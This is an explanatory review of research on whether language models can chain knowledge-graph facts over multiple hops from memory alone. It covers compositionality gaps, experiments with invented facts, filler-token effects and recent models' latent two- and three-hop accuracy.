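# Whether language models can generate multi-hop knowledge graph paths from memory alone

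## What it means to chain relations from memory

A knowledge graph stores facts as nodes, which are entities such as people, songs or cities, and links, which are the named relations between them. Freebase, a graph used in many of this field's experiments, contains around 88 million entities, 20 thousand relations and 126 million facts, according to *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023). A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It also holds facts, but they are spread across its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than stored as a list.

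A computer can find the mother of the singer of "Superstition" in a knowledge graph by following two links in turn. Researchers disagree about whether a language model can do the same from its weights, without consulting a graph, search engine or document. They disagree partly because they use the same words for different tasks.

### Triples, hops and paths

*A Survey on Knowledge Graphs* (2020) notes that no formal definition of a knowledge graph is widely accepted. Some definitions require a reasoner, a component that derives new facts from the stored ones. Work on language models usually needs only a set of entities, a set of relations and a set of facts. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) describes such a graph as a directed and labelled multigraph, meaning that every link has a direction and a name, and two entities can have several links between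 them.

One fact in the graph is a triple, written (entity, relation, entity). The running example here, which comes from Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, has two:

- (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder)
- (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula)

A hop is one step along one relation, so the song is one hop from Stevie Wonder and two from Lula. The relation path is the sequence of relations alone: singer, then mother. The full path adds every entity on the way: Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, because one hop ends there and the next begins there. (Luo and colleagues call the full path a "reasoning path"; Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Correcting on Graph*, call it a "knowledge path".)

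For longer chains, *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats each relation as a function. If e₀ is the starting entity and r₀ the first relation, then e₁ = r₀(e₀), e₂ = r₁(e₁), and so on up to the answer eₖ. A chain of k hops has k − 1 bridge entities. In this notation, the example is mother(singer(Superstition)) = Lula.

The notation assumes that a relation leads from an entity to exactly one other, which is true of "mother" but not of "child" or "cast member". Relations often have several values, and one relation path then corresponds to many full paths. Zhao and colleagues found that about half the questions in WebQSP, a standard set of questions over Freebase, have more than one answer, and 12% have more than ten.

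### One pass and many

Parametric memory is what a model can produce from its weights, without retrieved text or tools. Roughly, a model produces a word by first splitting its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turning each into a list of numbers. These lists go through a fixed stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens and from the weights. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. One trip through the stack is called a pass.

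The prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" requires one-hop recall, a single fact in a single pass, while "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" requires two facts. If the model must answer immediately, it has to use both facts before the last layer, even though the text never names Stevie Wonder. This is usually called latent multi-hop reasoning.

A model need not work through the hops in order, finding the singer in early layers and his mother in later ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, saw something like this order in a small eight-layer model that they trained on invented symbols. They could read off the bridge entity by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer rose after that. The order is less tidy in larger models trained on ordinary text. Liu and colleagues probed Llama 3 8B on four-hop questions that it answered correctly.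 On average, the final entity became readable around layer 4, and the first bridge entity only between layers 5 and 6.

When a model doesn't write out the intermediate entity, its second hop has to start from an unnamed entity, which may itself make recall harder. *ShadowBench* (2026) compared questions that name an entity with questions that hide the name. Accuracy on well-known entities was consistently lower when the name was hidden. For one group of these entities, a Qwen model's accuracy fell from 74% to 62%.

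Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, removes this limitation. Each token the model produces becomes part of the input to the next pass. Once the model has written "the singer is Stevie Wonder", the second hop is ordinary one-hop recall, because the name is in the input and all the layers are available again.

### Four tasks under one name

"Multi-hop reasoning from memory" can refer to any of the following.

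| Task | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a stated chain silently | "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" | Lula, at once |
| Writing out a stated chain | The same words | Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula |
| Producing only the relation path | The same words, as a question | singer, mother |
| Finding a path | Superstition and Lula | Any true chain of relations that connects them |

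A model that answers silently gives only the end point of a path. It can also reach the right answer through a shortcut that skips the bridge entity. If enough training text mentions the song and Lula together, the model can pair them without linking them through Stevie Wonder. If the model writes out the chain, readers can check the bridge entity.

Producing the relation path requires no facts about the particular song. Someone who had never heard of "Superstition" could still say that the path runs from the song to its singer and then to the singer's mother. The task is harder when the question doesn't state the relations. In an example from Luo and colleagues, finding Justin Bieber's brother requires going from Bieber to a parent and then to that parent's son, but the question mentions neither step.

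A usable relation path must also match the labels in the graph. In Freebase, the path from the biologist Theodor Schwann to the University of Bonn uses the relations "people.person.education" and "education.education.institution", and the bridge entity between them is a record coded m.0vzmxyk. A model could correctly state where Schwann studied and still have almost no chance of producing that code, so failing to reproduce a graph's path exactly does not always mean that the model lacks the underlying fact.

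In path finding, nobody tells the model which relations to follow. It has to choose them, and several answers may be right.

### What counts as memory alone

A model that writes text for itself is still working from memory alone, because nothing in that text comes from outside. If it writes "Stevie Wonder" on the way to "Lula", both names came from its weights. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) treat written reasoning this way in *Thinking to Recall*. With search disabled, they switched reasoning on and off in the same models and found that it produced correct answers that the models otherwise almost never gave, even to one-hop questions, which have no steps to work out. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the right reasoning for recall is whatever text draws out the memory, whether or not it is a deduction.

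A prompt that lists the relevant triples gives the model outside help. So does a method like *Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which blocks the model from writing any triple that the graph lacks. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, is a less obvious case. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to recite full paths from Freebase and then had it write paths for new questions. Those paths come from memory, even though the training examples came from a graph. A later stage of the method uses the graph to correct the paths, so they no longer come from memory alone.

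This choice explains some disagreements, because a researcher who allows a model only one pass and another who allows it a page of working can reach opposite verdicts on the same model and both be right. Some tests fall between the two. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* defines "latent" as answering immediately without any chain of thought, but its headline results come from prompts that end with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler contains no relevant facts, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. Gekhman and colleagues observed the same kind of effect on mostly one-hop questions. On one test, a model scored 21% with reasoning off and 26% when the sentence "Let me think." was repeated in place of its reasoning.

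### Why a chain is harder than a single fact

Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability 0.9, independently of the other hops. It would then get a two-hop chain right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), a three-hop chain 73% and a four-hop chain 66%. A model that seems reliable on single facts would get about a third of four-hop chains wrong.

The probability that every step in a chain succeeds is the product of each step's probability given that all the earlier steps succeeded, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. This rule holds even when the steps are not independent. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound* (Wan, Gao et al., 2025) applies it to questions that a model answers from a supplied text, and the arithmetic is the same for facts recalled from memory.

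Figures from Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, allow a rough check. They assembled 967 four-hop questions in multiple-choice form and measured accuracy both on whole questions and on each step, with the answers to earlier steps filled in. These are the results for models answering without written reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy on steps 1 to 4 | Product of the four | Accuracy on whole questions |
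|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86%, 87%, 85%, 66% | 42% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91%, 88%, 87%, 68% | 48% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89%, 87%, 86%, 66% | 44% | 45% |

The products are close to the measurements, though slightly low, but this agreement is weaker evidence for independence than it seems. Even when models answered all four steps correctly when asked separately, they got only about 60% of the whole questions right. They must therefore have answered many other questions correctly despite missing a step, which is not hard with four options to choose from. These two effects partly cancel. Each question also includes a calculation, so the questions are not pure chains of relations.

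Another reason hops aren't independent is that obscure entities tend to be linked to other obscure entities, so several hops fail together. If half of all chains run through famous entities, with 99% success per hop, and half through obscure ones, with 81%, the average per hop is still 90%. Over four hops, the famous chains succeed 96% of the time and the obscure ones 43%. The overall rate is 70%, which is far from either group's rate but slightly better than the 66% that independence predicts.

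There is some evidence that real chains drift this way. *LLMpedia* (2026) generated encyclopedia articles from a model's memory and followed the links in them to new subjects. The share of statements that checkers could confirm fell from 94% one hop from the start to 56% at six hops. Much of that fall probably reflects thin documentation rather than invention, because in a random sample of articles, checkers found only 1% of statements false but could not verify 30%. The model may also have stored obscure facts that it has trouble recalling. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that written reasoning helped most where direct recall of stored facts was weakest, so the success rate per hop depends on whether the model is allowed to write out its reasoning as well as on what it has stored.

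The chains discussed so far have fixed relations, whereas path finding requires the model to choose a relation at every hop. If each entity has 20 outgoing relations, as in the artificial graph that Zhang and colleagues built, there are 20 × 20 = 400 two-hop routes from a given start and 8,000 three-hop routes. Articles in *LLMpedia* have on average between 50 and 80 links, depending on the model. With 70 links per article, there would be 4,900 two-hop routes and 343,000 three-hop routes. These counts do not measure the work needed to find a path, because many routes converge on the same entity and a model does not have to try them one at a time.

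### Valid paths and true paths

Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), whose CREATE benchmark tests path finding, call a path structurally valid if each triple starts where the last one ended, and factual if every triple is true. A path can meet either condition without meeting the other. For example, the path (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder) followed by (Stevie Wonder, mother, Clara) is structurally valid, but its second triple is false. If the second triple were instead (Michael Jackson, mother, Katherine Jackson), both triples would be true but they would not connect.

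A short program can check structural validity by comparing names. Checking factuality requires a reference, and a knowledge graph is an imperfect one because it leaves out many true facts. Li and colleagues use a related standard, the "well-formed chain", which requires every triple to be in the graph and to include an entity already mentioned in the question or an earlier triple. This standard counts a true triple as an error if the graph lacks it. A path can also be valid and factual without answering the question. For example, (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder), (Stevie Wonder, occupation, musician) never reaches Lula.

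### Four views

Researchers' positions on what models can do from memory fall into roughly four groups.

- Models store individual facts but do not, in general, combine them unless training has shown them similar combinations.
- Recent models do combine facts silently, over two and sometimes three hops, and the earlier failures belonged to weaker models.
- Models can follow a chain from memory provided that they write down each step, since every bridge entity then becomes part of the text they work from.
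- Models can outline a path, in the sense of naming plausible relations in a plausible order, but need the graph to supply or correct the entities along it.

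## The view that models store facts but do not combine them

Researchers who doubt that models combine facts point to cases where a model answers two questions correctly but fails a third that requires both answers. For example, a model correctly answers who sang "Superstition" and who Stevie Wonder's mother is, but gets it wrong when asked who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is. If the model lacked either fact, its failure would not be evidence about whether it can combine facts.

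### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022 to measure this failure. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those whose single hops it answers correctly. If a model answers both single hops correctly for 80 two-hop questions, but answers only 60 of the two-hop questions themselves correctly, its gap is 20/80, or 25%.

They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, on questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, accuracy on single hops rose faster with model size than accuracy on whole questions, so the gap between the two did not shrink.

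In later models, the gap does shrink with size, but slowly. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found that it fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model tested (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion). In OLMo 2, another family of open models, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. Each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the largest Llama did no better than the 70-billion-parameter version. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that writes out its reasoning before answering.

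These figures are averages over four tasks, only two of which require chaining facts about the world. One goes from a park to its country to the country's capital, and the other goes from a book to its author to the author's birth year. The remaining tasks are computing a sum and translating a word's opposite into Spanish. The prompts gave ten input-output pairs without stating the task, so some errors may come from the model inferring the wrong task.

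Khandelwal and Pavlick tested a smaller Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, on a wider set of 18 tasks. Its gap ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. The share of a task's examples for which the model got every hop right did not correlate with the share for which it also got the full composition right (r² = 0.00). On this evidence, a model's ability to do each hop poorly predicts whether it can combine them.

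Obscure facts are not the cause. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* is a 2026 paper whose tests include 20 very familiar chains, such as the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives these scores for three small models:

| Model | First hop | Second hop | Joined question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
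| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The typical wrong answer was the bridge entity. For example, a model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country answered "Denmark", completing the first hop but not the second.

Newer and much larger models also have a gap. The Omanic results for GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries imply a gap of about 40%, though on four-hop questions.

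### Testing each hop separately

A wrong answer does not usually show which hop failed. Yang and colleagues therefore looked inside three sizes of LLaMA-2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, and tested each hop separately. Their 45,595 prompts came from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and covered 52 kinds of chain, such as "mother of song's singer".

"Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?" tested the first hop by checking whether the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" leads the model to recall Stevie Wonder internally. It took the list of numbers that a layer produces at the end of the phrase, converted it into word probabilities the way the model normally converts the last layer's output, and read off the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". It then changed the phrase so that it no longer described him, by changing either the starting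 entity ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). The first hop counted as a success if the original phrase gave the higher probability, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

For the second hop, Yang and colleagues tested whether the model uses the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, once it has recalled him. If it does, it should complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" in much the same way as "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p and q are the two sets of next-word probabilities, their consistency is −½[H(p, q) + H(q, p)], where H is cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set predicts the other. To push the model towards Stevie Wonder, they replaced the layer's output x with x + α∇R(x), where R is the recall of the bridge entity. The second hop counted as a success if consistency rose as α increased from zero, which would again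 happen 50% of the time by chance.

The percentages below are for whichever layer gave the highest success rate.

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, starting entity changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |
| Kinds of chain above 80% on the first hop (starting entity changed) | 18 of 52 | 25 of 52 | 34 of 52 |
| Kinds of chain above 80% on the second hop | 10 of 52 | 7 of 52 | 5 of 52 |

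The larger models were better at working out whom the phrase described, but not at using the result. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why the compositionality gap did not shrink in GPT-3.

The same data are also evidence against the claim that models never combine facts. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 kinds of chain passed a strict test for both hops together. The second-hop test is also loose. It records only whether consistency rises or falls, not by how much, and it doesn't check whether the model's answer is right. It follows one layer at a time and would miss a chain that the model completes by another route, so Yang and colleagues regard their figures as a possible lower bound.

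### Teaching models invented facts

Correct answers about real facts are hard to interpret because they may come from a shortcut. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by using made-up facts, so a model could not have memorised the answers in its original training.

Researchers invented 693 pairs of linked facts, each giving a person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts. To teach the models to combine facts, the training data for 450 of the pairs also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243 pairs, the models saw only the single facts and were then tested on the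 two-hop question. Each question appeared in 30 wordings.

The models recalled the single facts perfectly and, with chain of thought, answered the new two-hop questions with high accuracy. When they had to answer immediately, all four performed at chance.

Balesni and colleagues also measured Llama's and Qwen's loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the correct answer. The loss on the correct cities was almost the same as the loss on cities shuffled at random among the questions, so the models gave the correct city about as much probability as a city from another question. Neither changing the mix of training examples nor training the two facts into successive layers made a difference.

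In an earlier version of the paper, *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) suggested that this failure might be a fundamental limitation of language models. They compared it to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer the question that runs from B to A. They also tested nine leading models of the time on real facts, keeping only questions whose single hops the model could answer. Without chain of thought, the models got every question wrong in more than half of the question categories.

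Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions about invented people without writing out the intermediate step when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is compatible with the sceptical view, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing allows the model to pair the two directly. When facts about ten other couples separated the two facts, accuracy fell to chance, though the loss remained slightly better than random. In the LessWrong discussion of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a commenter who had repeated a version with three other couples reported getting about 25% right in one run, against roughly 5% in the paper. The paper's team replied that results vary a good deal from run to run.

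### One invented fact and one real one

The later version of the paper added an experiment that changed its conclusion. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B only the first link, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and then asked who created her favorite programming language. The model had learned the second link, from Scala to Martin Odersky, in its original training. They built 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each and asked 63 types of two-hop question.

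The model recalled the invented links more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. Nadia does not exist, so the model cannot have read the answer anywhere. Balesni and colleagues take this as proof that language models can combine two separately learned facts without written reasoning.

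The score is also low. If the model had combined the facts whenever it had both, it would have answered about 64% of the questions correctly (0.99 × 0.65). It reached less than a third of that, a compositionality gap of nearly 70%. In the forum discussion, one author called two-hop latent reasoning "unreliable" and said they had not meant to suggest that it "just works".

A newly learned fact can also supply the second hop. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, taught the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7b invented facts. Some supplied the first hop, such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", which implies that people in his city speak Japanese. Others supplied the second, such as "John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo", which implies that he is the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. In both cases, the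 right answer rose towards the top of a list of candidates as training went on. Ranking the right answer highly is easier than producing it outright, and the two hops were always connected by a city.

### Whether fine-tuning is to blame

A few hundred facts drilled into a model at the end of training may be stored differently from facts that appeared thousands of times in ordinary text. If so, the failure to combine two invented facts would be a by-product of how the experiment taught them.

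Balesni and colleagues accept that this worry is reasonable and give two replies. First, they used the 30 wordings to make the models learn the facts rather than particular sentences, and the success with chain of thought suggests that the models did. Second, the reversal curse affects facts from both ordinary training and fine-tuning, so the two kinds of storage share at least one weakness. A third reply is that a fact about Nadia from fine-tuning did combine with a real one in the mixed experiment, so fine-tuned facts evidently have some use in chaining.

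The difference between Scala and Hay still needs an explanation. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from the bridge entity's two roles. The model learns to produce Hay as an answer from "Russ is married to Hay", and to start from Hay in the fact about Hay's birthplace. To answer a two-hop question silently, it must use the answer to the first hop as the starting point for the second, and the internal form that suits one role may not suit the other. The model avoids this mismatch when it writes Hay's name down before the second hop.

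This account doesn't explain why real bridge entities work better. When a commenter asked about this in the discussion of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, an author replied, "We don't have a good explanation," but guessed that a bridge entity might have to occur in many facts, in both roles, or in other two-hop questions. Another commenter similarly suggested that training on only two facts about Hay doesn't require a model to form a single concept of Hay, whereas Scala already connects many facts.

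Six months later that commenter reported a small experiment that trained models on some of the links within sets of matched items (a country, a colour, a number, an animal and so on). With sets of six items, a Pythia 70M-class model, which is tiny by current standards, learned to fill in links that were not in its training data after training on 12 of the 30 possible links. A larger model, Gemma 3 1B, failed under a training method that needs less compute. The commenter had not written the work up, so it is only weak evidence that training on more interlinked facts about an entity helps.

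The invented names may also have made the task harder. Balesni and colleagues chose single-token names, many of them ordinary English words such as "Hay" and "Showing". A model has to treat these words as a person and a city, although its original training connects them with quite different things. This did not prevent one-hop recall, but it could make "Hay" a particularly poor bridge between two facts.

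### Models trained from scratch

Training a model from scratch removes the difference between what it learned in its original training and what fine-tuning added, but the models used are much smaller. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained models of up to 15 million parameters on facts about made-up people, each with 17 relations to other people.

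They compared three ways in which a model could answer two-hop questions about such a population. Counting only the relations between people, it could store:

- every two-hop answer separately, which takes 17 × 17 = 289 entries per person;
- each single fact once, and look facts up twice in a row, which takes 17 entries;
- each single fact twice, with one copy for use as a first hop and one for use as a second, which takes 34.

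Earlier work found that a model can hold about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. Given that limit, the amount the models learned best fit the third scheme. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, the amount they learned came closer to fitting the second.

The pattern of successes and failures was consistent with this. Suppose Bob's mother is Ann and Ann's boss is Mary. The models could answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" without having seen that question, but only if training had used "Bob's mother" as the first hop of some other question and "Ann's boss" as the second hop of another. If either fact had appeared only on its own, the models could recall it but not combine it with the other.

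Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, ran a similar test with facts written in ordinary English. They created 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend, an enemy and six attributes such as a birthday, and divided them into two groups. The training text included two-hop statements about the first group but only single facts about the second. They tried nine ways of writing the extra training text, including plain triples like those in a knowledge graph.

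With the best of the nine formats, a version of GPT-2 correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in the first group who were left out of a later round of question-and-answer training. For the second group, it correctly answered 1%, even though it got 82% of the single hops right. No format raised accuracy for the second group above 2%. In a separate test without the extra text, making the model six times larger made no difference.

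Even the 76% may overstate the model's ability to chain facts. The original training text already included two-hop facts about those people, so the model could have recalled some of them whole. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% throughout, as one would expect if the model had learned particular two-hop facts without learning to chain. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model learned associations tied to particular people from the extra text, rather than a reusable procedure.

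Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, report the same failure for bridge entities. A standard model answered almost no two-hop questions when the bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example. But some redesigned networks did far better under one form of training.

Exposure to chains during training is not always necessary for silent two-hop answers, though Karmim and colleagues describe it as a necessary condition. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen appeared in no chain during training, yet Llama 3 8B could sometimes get from her to the creator of Scala. A researcher on Johnston and colleagues' paper raised the same puzzle in the forum discussion. Scala may well have served as a bridge in the model's original training, but the link from Nadia to Scala had only ever appeared alone, which would have been enough to make that team's small models fail.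 Either larger models trained on ordinary text learn a more general way of chaining facts, or a familiar bridge entity makes up for an unfamiliar starting entity.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) supports the distinction between reciting a fact and using it. It separates "active" facts, from which a model can infer new ones, from "inert" facts, which it can only recall. Testing whether a simple linear formula could read a fact from the model's internal numbers before fine-tuning predicted the fact's later usefulness better than testing whether the model could recall it. The experiment involved statistical guesses rather than two-hop chains, so the parallel is loose.

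The evidence therefore shows that models sometimes combine facts, but that knowing both links is often not enough, especially when the entities are unfamiliar. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% score on two-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* is consistent with this, because the questions involve well-known facts, and ordinary text uses well-known entities in many different combinations.

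Most entities in a large knowledge graph are not well known. Each of Freebase's 126 million facts links two entities, so its 88 million entities average fewer than three facts each. Ordinary text may mention an entity more often than the graph does, and paths tend to run through better-connected entities. Even so, a model producing paths across the whole graph would need many bridge entities that resemble Hay more than Scala.

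## The view that recent models combine facts without writing them out

The failures of GPT-3, LLaMA-2 and GPT-4o may reflect the limits of those particular models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued this in January 2026 in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. He asked older and newer models the same kinds of questions and required them to answer immediately. On two-hop questions, GPT-4 got about 10% right, while Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model released in late 2025, got 60%.

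### Questions that run through numbers

Most of Greenblatt's questions begin with a fact whose value is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, someone's age at death, or the number of representatives a US state has in Congress. That number then identifies something else, such as the state that joined the Union in that position, the element with that atomic number, or the winner of an Oscar or Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus the number. Longer questions go on from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from a prizewinner to a date of birth.

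One three-hop question that Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly asks for the flower of a US state. The state's place in the order of joining the Union equals the age at which the poet Alexander Pushkin died. The chain is:

- (Alexander Pushkin, age at death, 37)
- (37, state that joined the Union in this position, Nebraska)
- (Nebraska, state flower, goldenrod)

The bridge entities are 37 and Nebraska. The model had to answer "goldenrod" immediately, and any working before the answer counted as an error.

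Very little text is likely to mention Pushkin and goldenrod together, so a model probably hasn't memorised the pairing. Greenblatt chose unrelated facts for this reason, and also avoided descriptions that function almost as names. Writers so often introduce Andrew Johnson as "the 17th US president" that a model may treat the phrase as his name, which would make a two-hop question about him closer to a one-hop question.

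A model could also score well by guessing if many questions had the same answer. Each type of question therefore has many possible answers, and always giving the most common one scores under 5%. The values in the middle of a chain are varied in the same way, because if most chains had 37 in the middle, a model could assume 37 and skip the first hop.

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, got 99.7% of the single hops right. When it could write out its reasoning, it got 96.8% of the full questions right. So when it had to answer the same questions immediately, very few of its failures were due to missing knowledge.

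### How the models scored

The table shows accuracy with and without filler, which is irrelevant text added after the question.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. Guessing alone can score almost 5%, so Opus 4's 7% is weak evidence of three-hop chaining, and the main evidence comes from Gemini.

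Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. A commenter on the study noted that Opus 4.5 costs a third as much and may simply be smaller. Opus 4.5 must have scored below 31% on two-hop questions despite knowing almost all the individual facts, which implies a compositionality gap of about 70% or more. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap that large in the smallest Llama 3 model they tested, though they used different questions.

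Gemini's lead over Opus 4 may also come partly from better recall. When Greenblatt kept only two-hop questions about better-known facts, all of them ending in a state or an element, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is much better at recalling prizewinners, which that version left out. The examples in the prompt also changed, which may have affected the scores.

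The third hop seems to be about as hard as the second. A two-hop question requires one join between facts, and a three-hop question requires two. If Gemini makes each join with probability 0.60, independently of the other, it should get 0.60² = 36% of three-hop questions right, and it got 34%. Without filler, the same calculation gives 0.46² = 21%, and the measured rate was 18%.

The calculation fails at four hops, where it predicts 0.60³ = 22% but Gemini scored near chance. One possible reason is that the model runs out of layers before it reaches the end of the chain. The questions also differ, since all of Greenblatt's published four-hop examples use either the day of the month someone was born or a state's number of counties as an intermediate step. A model may state such facts correctly when asked directly and still have trouble using them in the middle of a chain.

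### Filler tokens and repeated questions

The filler, a count from 1 to 300, gives the model more positions where it can compute in parallel, each of which can use the question and earlier positions. It does not add layers, so it does not directly increase the number of sequential steps the model can perform.

Filler nearly doubled accuracy for Gemini on three-hop questions and for Opus 4 on two-hop questions. Repeating the question several times helped about as much, and accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of filler or the number of repeats.

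Results on competition mathematics problems are evidence against another possible explanation, that filler works by signalling that a problem is hard and needs a careful answer. Filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on these problems from 45% to 51%, and changing how the prompt explained the filler made almost no difference. Rows of dots and Latin placeholder text helped about as much as counting.

Researchers outside Google and Anthropic cannot see what happens inside Gemini or Claude during the filler, so Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models with downloadable weights. One of their tasks was to give a letter from a name that the question only described, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Adding filler after the question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and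 Kimi's from 69% to 75%. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on a question it has already read.

Brauer and colleagues then converted the models' internal numbers at the filler positions into word probabilities, much as Yang and colleagues did with LLaMA-2. For letter questions that the models had answered correctly, the unnamed city or element was among the two most probable words in 67% of cases for DeepSeek and 62% for Kimi. In those cases, the bridge entity was present inside the model while the visible text contained only dots or a count.

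Even if a bridge entity can be read from the model's internal state, the model might not use it to produce the answer. To test this, the team copied the internal state at the filler positions from one sum, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, into another sum that added the same number to a different person's age. With 100 dots as filler, the first sum's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore held information that the model used.

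The same method shows that when DeepSeek gave the wrong sum of two atomic numbers, it had usually recalled both numbers without combining them. In these cases, both numbers were readable at the filler positions but their sum was not.

Filler does not help every model on every task. It raised DeepSeek's accuracy on two-fact sums only from 21% to 24%. It helped Qwen 3 480B, another large open model, a little on letter questions and not at all on sums.

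### Recalling facts side by side

Greenblatt also asked for sums, to distinguish recalling two facts from using the first to find the second. In "atomic number of tantalum plus the age at which Rosalind Franklin died", neither fact depends on the other, so the model can recall them in parallel.

Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of two-fact sums and 60% of two-hop questions right with filler, and 87% and 46% without it. Opus 4.5 got 86% of the sums right when the prompt repeated the question five times. Both models could evidently recall two facts at once and add them.

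Greenblatt then added a step that depended on the sum, asking for the element with that atomic number. Gemini's accuracy fell to 36% and Opus 4.5's to 7%. The added fact is easy to recall on its own, since Opus 4.5 had almost no trouble with single hops. The models struggled to recall a new fact from a number they had just worked out.

Recalling facts in parallel also has limits. Greenblatt had guessed that models might get about half of five-fact sums right, and they did worse. But their errors were often small. On six-fact sums, Gemini came within 10 of the right total 75% of the time, although half of the totals were above 288.

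The second comparison removed the need to recall facts. For each hop, the prompt included a table of all the possible facts, such as every year and its Nobel laureate in physics. Opus 4.5 could then follow a chain by matching entries from one table to the next. When the prompt also repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop questions correctly without writing out any intermediate steps.

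Opus 4.5 therefore has enough layers to follow several links in a row when the links are in the prompt. This does not prove that it has enough layers to do the same from memory, because recalling a fact from the weights may take more layers than finding a matching entry in the prompt. If so, the model would run out of layers after fewer links when working from memory.

### Leo Gao's prediction

In January 2023 Leo Gao, an AI researcher, predicted that language models would go on struggling to combine facts without chain of thought. Gao turned this into two questions on Manifold, a prediction market site, asking whether a model would be able to answer each of the following without written reasoning by 2026:

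- What is uranium's atomic number plus the mathematician Euler's age at death? (92 + 76 = 168)
- Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube? (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead)

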